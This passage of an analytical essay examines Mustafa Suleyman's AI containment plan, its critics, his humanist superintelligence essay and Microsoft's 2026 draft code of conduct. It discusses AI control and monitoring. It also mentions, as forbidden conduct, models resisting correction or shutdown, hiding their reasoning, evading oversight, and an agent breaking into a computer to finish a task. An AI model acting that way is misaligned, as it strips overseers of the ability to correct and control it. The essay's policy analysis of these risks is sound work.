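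He also warns that openness about knowledge "should no longer be the default". So he wants people to share their failures but hold back some of their discoveries, and a failure can also be a discovery of that kind. A detailed account of how an AI model helped a user design a pathogen would show other companies what to fix, but also show other users what to ask. His proposal therefore depends heavily on whether failures can be shared "safely". The incident alerts in the Paris Call would be a modest start, if the companies that signed it keep their word.

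The ninth step is popular movements. Suleyman notes that people in technology like to say "we can fix the problems", although "there is no functional 'we' here". He proposes building one, partly through citizens' assemblies. In *Containment for AI* he compares this to how growing demand for green energy pushed companies and governments to act. Mitcham and Fuchs find that the chapter's own "we" means the authors in one place, the industry in another, and elsewhere the West or all of humanity. They are right to object, because a plan has to specify who should do what. AI has not yet produced a public movement on the scale of environmentalism.

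Suleyman's tenth step is coherence, meaning that the other nine should reinforce each other. He calls the result the narrow path. The path has no end, since containment is a balance that societies have to keep maintaining. 80,000 Hours summarised this step as not relying too much on delay and moving towards arrangements that are at least somewhat stable.

The plan's greatest weakness is its lack of coherence. The US treats China as an enemy in carrying out the third step, but the seventh requires China's cooperation. The two steps could work together if the US offered to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. Otherwise, success with one makes the other harder. In November 2026 the US tightened its controls on China, and neither country signed the Paris Call.

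### Objections to the plan

Mitcham and Fuchs call the proposals the "most provocative and problematic aspect of the book", and many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't lift people out of poverty. They argue that a moon landing has an agreed goal and a clear end, whereas international AI safety is a "wicked problem", where people disagree about what the problem is and can't tell when they have solved it. Worley also thinks the remedies are unrealistic, because of bureaucracy and cost, but accepts the steps as a starting point for discussion.

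Other reviewers were kinder. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa praised the steps as concrete and practical, and thought the ideas on tax and company structure deserved more attention. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said it was hardly fair to criticise Suleyman for not single-handedly solving one of humanity's most complex problems. The Apollo comparison is stronger than Mitcham and Fuchs allow if it applies only to the first step. Designing an off switch is partly an engineering problem, which money can help solve, and Suleyman deals with the politics under other headings.

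Suleyman's best reply to the charge of naivety is that he promised only marginal gains. But these may not be enough if, as he also writes, on the narrow path "all it takes is one misstep to tumble into the abyss". If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Halving the annual risk would be a considerable achievement, but it would still leave a chance of about 39%. The steps would have to keep lowering the annual risk, and Suleyman gives little reason to expect this beyond the hope that each measure makes the next one easier.

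Khooshabeh and Underwood doubt that nation-states can contain the wave without giving up some sovereignty. They add that governments compete by choice and are free to choose differently. The options they see range from a world government to much smaller sacrifices of power. Suleyman replies in *Containment for AI* that the work will not "rest entirely on national leaders", since companies, consumers and citizens have to take part. His proposed audit authority would also require states to give up fairly little sovereignty. In his essay with Ian Bremmer, which GZERO Media summarised, he said that states can learn to govern AI before it is too late.

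Events since then partly support both sides. The measures with legal force, the EU's powers and the American chip rule, came from states acting together or alone, which supports Suleyman's view that states matter most. But the EU can police only its own market, the US used its rule against a competitor, and the broader Paris agreement has no legal force, roughly as Khooshabeh and Underwood would have predicted.

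In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection, that restricting who has AI is the wrong goal. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

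Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm. After automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that interrupt trading, rather than trying to stop people owning trading software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Shapiro offers similar reassurance about biology. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He went to prison for three years, and there had been no similar reports when Shapiro wrote, five years after the announcement.

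Much of Suleyman's plan survives this objection. Better-informed governments, honest reports of failures and a safety net for people who lose their jobs would all make society more resilient. The dispute is mainly over choke points, licences and non-proliferation. Suleyman has a good answer here, which is that slow adoption protects people only from users who adopt slowly. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, and should, but a criminal needs no approval. AI has also improved very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, so the gap between what a cautious institution does and what a reckless individual can do with it has probably grown. In a paper that the Center for AI Safety promotes, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also make non-proliferation one of three strategies, alongside deterrence.

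It is unclear whether restriction can work. Suleyman wanted to limit open-source models, but he told Wiblin that someone had compared this to catching rain in one's hands. He thought this was "a very good rebuttal" and agreed that the task was "insanely hard", though he still wanted people to discuss it. Giansiracusa objected that many experts think wide distribution is the best way to find and fix a system's faults.

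Restriction and resilience can be combined, as in Esvelt's plan to restrict dangerous information only until the defences are ready. The same approach could work for at least some AI risks. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer could first give it to the people who maintain important programs, let them fix what they find, and release it more widely some months later. The restriction would only have to last long enough for the repairs, which is much easier than making it last for ever.

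## What the 2025 essay kept and what it changed

The ten steps gave governments most of the work, and by late 2025 governments had done little of it. Suleyman now ran an AI developer, so he could at least decide what to build. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported, until the two companies revised the contract that October. Microsoft kept its early access to OpenAI's best models, and Suleyman said it was now also "free to pursue our own superintelligence".

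On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. He published an essay the same day to explain the team's purpose. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) defines humanist superintelligence (HSI) as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". HSI systems would "tend towards the domain specific", have limited autonomy and remain subordinate to humans. His three examples are an AI companion for everyone who wants one, medical superintelligence, and AI that helps make clean energy cheap and plentiful.

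### What stayed the same

Containment is still the precondition for everything else. In 2023 Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote that without it every other discussion of technology, even of its benefits, was "inconsequential", and admitted that "right now no one has such a plan". The 2025 essay is partly a recruitment advertisement, yet in a section called "Containment is necessary" Suleyman says that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone can guarantee that superintelligence is safe. As in the book, he asks readers to tell him if he is wrong.

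Suleyman still thinks everybody has to take part. He says every laboratory, start-up and government must stay alert, and must contain and align a superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity" because it could keep improving itself. The book also described the narrow path as requiring effort that never ends.

Suleyman still judges technology by whether it serves people. In the book, he writes that a technology can work perfectly and still fail if it damages lives or makes societies ungovernable. In the essay, he says that any technology that doesn't help people live happier, healthier lives is a failure, "and we should reject it". This is a tougher position than in the book, where he thought moratoriums unlikely and said that stepping away was "no option". But he doesn't explain how anyone could reject a technology if its spread follows what he called a seemingly immutable law.

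### What changed

The biggest change is in what people have to contain. The book's definition of containment includes the ability to "close down technologies". In the essay, Suleyman asks how "to contain (secure and control)" a system whose designers intend it to keep getting smarter than they are, which is close to what AI safety researchers already meant by containment. His main fear shifted from too many people controlling powerful tools in 2023 to nobody controlling one in 2025. He mentions the old fear only in passing, treating "bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers" as a further complication.

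Suleyman treated superintelligence as a distant distraction in 2023, but it is now his goal. He calls humanist superintelligence (HSI) "the superintelligence I want to build", and justifies this by saying that models which reason step by step had taken AI past "an inflection point". That is a respectable reason to change his mind, but he never tells readers that he has done so.

Suleyman has also lowered the bar for AGI. In the book, an AGI had to surpass the smartest humans, while in the essay it only has to "match human performance at all tasks". Some systems that would only just have counted as AGI under the book's definition might therefore count as superintelligence under the essay's, so a forecast based on one definition doesn't apply to the other.

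The essay doesn't mention synthetic biology, and Suleyman now writes of "the coming wave of superintelligence". The essay treats the nation-state, the book's main agent of containment, as one participant among many. Suleyman still wants "societal boundaries, norms and laws" and coordination between companies and governments, but proposes no audits, licences or treaties.

Instead he proposes a kind of product. This makes sense for a chief executive, who can choose what his company builds but can't sign a treaty. It also answers a fair complaint that the ten steps depended too much on other people. But in the book he wrote that failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" and depends on how people govern and use it. If so, even a well-designed product can only be a small part of the answer.

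### Is the essay averse to pessimism?

In the book, Suleyman accused technology leaders of avoiding pessimism and wrote that containing technology "means overcoming pessimism aversion". In the essay, however, he praises humanism for its ability to "fight off orthodoxy, totalitarian tendencies, pessimism".

More than that one word supports the charge. In the book he objected when people accused worriers of "overlooking the amazing good" of technology, but in the essay he remarks that it is "easy to overlook the amazing things technology has already delivered". He also seems to have joined the founders' side of the boardroom argument about jobs, as he now says HSI will "support and grow human roles, not take them away". That claim is hard to reconcile with his forecast, three months later, that AI would soon automate most computer-based tasks.

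The book's dilemma is largely gone from the essay too. Suleyman says humanist superintelligence will give people "all the goodness of science and invention" without the uncontrollable risks. He even says that it will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". This can't be right, because a company can only know that a very capable system will always serve people if somebody has worked out how to make it do so, and he said a few paragraphs earlier that nobody had.

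However, Suleyman doesn't play down the bad news in the section on containment. He takes runaway AI more seriously there than he did when he talked to Wiblin in 2023, and he has continued to sound alarmed since. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports one such warning, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes him on a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization". He may also mean something different by "pessimism". Next to orthodoxy and totalitarianism, the word suggests giving up on progress, which someone who expects trouble need not do. Even as the author of the book, Suleyman called himself an optimist "by default".

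The charge is therefore only partly fair. Suleyman openly describes the danger of superintelligence in general as unsolved, but he is much less frank about the version he wants to build, which he presents as though it had mostly solved the problem.

### Testing the design against the four features

Suleyman doesn't check HSI against the four features that he once said made the wave so hard to contain. A design meant to replace most of a containment plan should address those features.

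HSI directly addresses two of them, omni-use and autonomy, by limiting which domains a system can work in and how far it can act on its own. A system that can only diagnose disease can't also commit fraud. Both limits can work. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, could do nothing else, and never needed containing. If developers could build a medical equivalent, Suleyman would be right that it "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges".

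Asymmetry remains a problem because a narrow system can still be very dangerous. A model with superhuman knowledge of viruses and no other ability would be domain-specific, and it might act only when instructed, but one malicious user could do enormous harm with it. The professor described this danger at the seminar. The 2025 essay awkwardly drops synthetic biology from the argument just as medicine becomes its best example.

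Microsoft does address asymmetry in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which commits the company to tracking capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The company models how each could cause harm and uses the results to guide its testing. This is useful, but it covers only Microsoft's models, not those a hobbyist might download from another developer.

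Suleyman also leaves the problem of hyper-evolution largely unresolved. He recognises it when he says that containment must continue in perpetuity, but nothing in the design slows the technology down, and he wants people to "celebrate and accelerate" it. He also doesn't say whether an HSI system would be allowed to improve itself. The limits on a system that did so might not last, but banning self-improvement might let less cautious developers overtake Microsoft, and he concedes that unsafe systems might "develop faster and operate more freely".

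| Feature | HSI's answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-use | Systems for particular domains | A general model may lie underneath |
| Autonomy | "Real restrictions on autonomy" | No stated limit |
| Asymmetry | Little in the essay | A narrow system can help one person do great harm |
| Hyper-evolution | Permanent vigilance | Nothing slows development |

The strength of the first answer depends on where the limit is. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft's researchers tested on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another picks the tests, and the other three challenge the leading theory, watch the cost and check for mistakes.

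Suleyman reports that MAI-DxO got 85% of the cases right, whereas human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. The result is impressive, but his comparison slightly overstates the system's advantage. The 20% was the doctors' average, not their maximum, and they worked without the colleagues, textbooks or search engines they could normally consult on a difficult case. MAI-DxO spent about 20% less than the doctors when it scored 80%. The researchers got the 85% from a different setting, configured for maximum accuracy.

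MAI-DxO, however, is an "orchestrator", a set of instructions and procedures that directs a general-purpose model, rather than a domain-specific model. It scored best with OpenAI's o3, which solved nearly 79% of the cases on its own, so most of the medical ability was already in a model that could also write software or plan a marketing campaign. The limit is in the product built around the model. That may be enough to protect a hospital, where the staff see only a diagnostic tool, but it does little to contain o3, which remains general for anyone who has access to it.

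The other two examples are hardly narrow either. The AI companion would help people to "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", which covers most of life. The energy system would work on batteries, power grids, supply chains, carbon removal and fusion. Limiting a system to one domain restricts it little if a domain can be that broad. Even a collection of truly narrow systems could become general if an orchestrator could call on all of them.

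### From the essay to a code of conduct

In December 2025 Suleyman promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that could "run away from us". *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported the pledge alongside his statement that Microsoft had to train "frontier models of all scales" to become self-sufficient. The two are compatible as long as somebody can tell when a system is about to become uncontrollable. Suleyman named no test for this and no outsider to apply it. He argued in his book that developers will not stop voluntarily, which is a reason to doubt the pledge.

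In a January 2026 post, Suleyman put containment before alignment. That order is sensible because developers can't yet reliably confirm that a model is aligned with human interests, so they need to be able to stop one that isn't.

The most detailed statement of the programme came on 14 September 2026, when Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code for its in-house models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), and Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) sets out the draft's central rules: Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.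 An agent that broke into a computer to finish its task would have failed, even if the result was good.

Other rules forbid models to hide their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, models also mustn't evade human oversight, carry out offensive cyber operations or help anyone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ban on helping with weapons is a better response to asymmetry than anything in the essay.

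The Code is company policy and has no legal force, so Microsoft can rewrite it. Microsoft had not used it to train any models when it published the draft. Woollacott reports that the company planned to release a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use that to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had apparently not released it by early December. The rules cover only in-house models, not the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells.

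*Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes the draft as calling "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligence one of humanity's greatest challenges. But the rule on shutdown is about alignment, because training a model not to resist its off switch shapes what the model is inclined to do. Containment would mean that the switch works even if the model resists, as the "bulletproof off switch" in the first of the ten steps would have to. The rules on clear communication and visible reasoning do more for containment in the book's sense, because they make a model easier to monitor. Still, Suleyman puts containment before alignment, and Microsoft has published the alignment part of the plan in much more detail.

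In the same week, Suleyman began a public argument with Anthropic, whose researchers take seriously the possibility that AI models have welfare. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports his claim that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that granting models any rights would make "the AI containment and alignment challenge even harder". He has a point about control, since it is harder to justify switching off something that has rights. But that difficulty isn't evidence about whether models have feelings, so it is no reason to deny that they do.

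Most of Microsoft's new models are not domain-specific in the way the essay led readers to expect. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* lists models for transcription, speech, images and code. These are specialised by the kind of material they handle, and none is built for medicine or energy. The fifth model, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model for "the complex problems that matter most". None of the five is a superintelligence, so they don't break any promise, but MAI-Thinking-1, which has no obvious domain, is the most likely to lead to one.

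### Safety or product positioning?

All this could be seen as marketing. Suleyman's team appeared within weeks of the contract change that allowed it, and Microsoft needed a way to distinguish itself from companies that had started earlier. Claude, which he warns about, is a competitor's product. In the essay he rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) read the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race. Microsoft AI now uses "Humanist Superintelligence" as the headline on its home page, above a range of commercial models and a testimonial from the advertising group WPP about image generation.

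Suleyman has been open about his enthusiasm for speed. He used "accelerationists" when he talked to Axios about the launch, and The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence 'aligned to human values' in shift from OpenAI* applied the label to him, along with the phrase "very tough tradeoff".

Suleyman replies that humanist superintelligence combines a commitment to people with a commitment to faster innovation, "but in that order", with avoiding harm first. He told Semafor that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be a "crazy suicide mission", and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But in the same Semafor interview, he spoke of pursuing humanist superintelligence and accelerating technology "simultaneously", and he told Fortune that he wanted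 a team culture devoted to "the absolute frontier" of research. A company can't always put control first and stay at the frontier if keeping control means giving up some capability.

Suleyman argued for containment at book length before Microsoft hired him, which is the strongest evidence of his sincerity. It would be odd to dismiss that argument as a sales pitch, although he was selling AI then too. He could also be sincere and marketing a product at the same time, and a company that competes on safety may push others to do the same. A useful test is whether Microsoft ever gives up something valuable to keep AI under control, such as by delaying its best model or accepting an outside inspector's veto. It may not have faced that choice yet. It advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as having "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price", and a company that is still catching up has less to give up than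 one in the lead.
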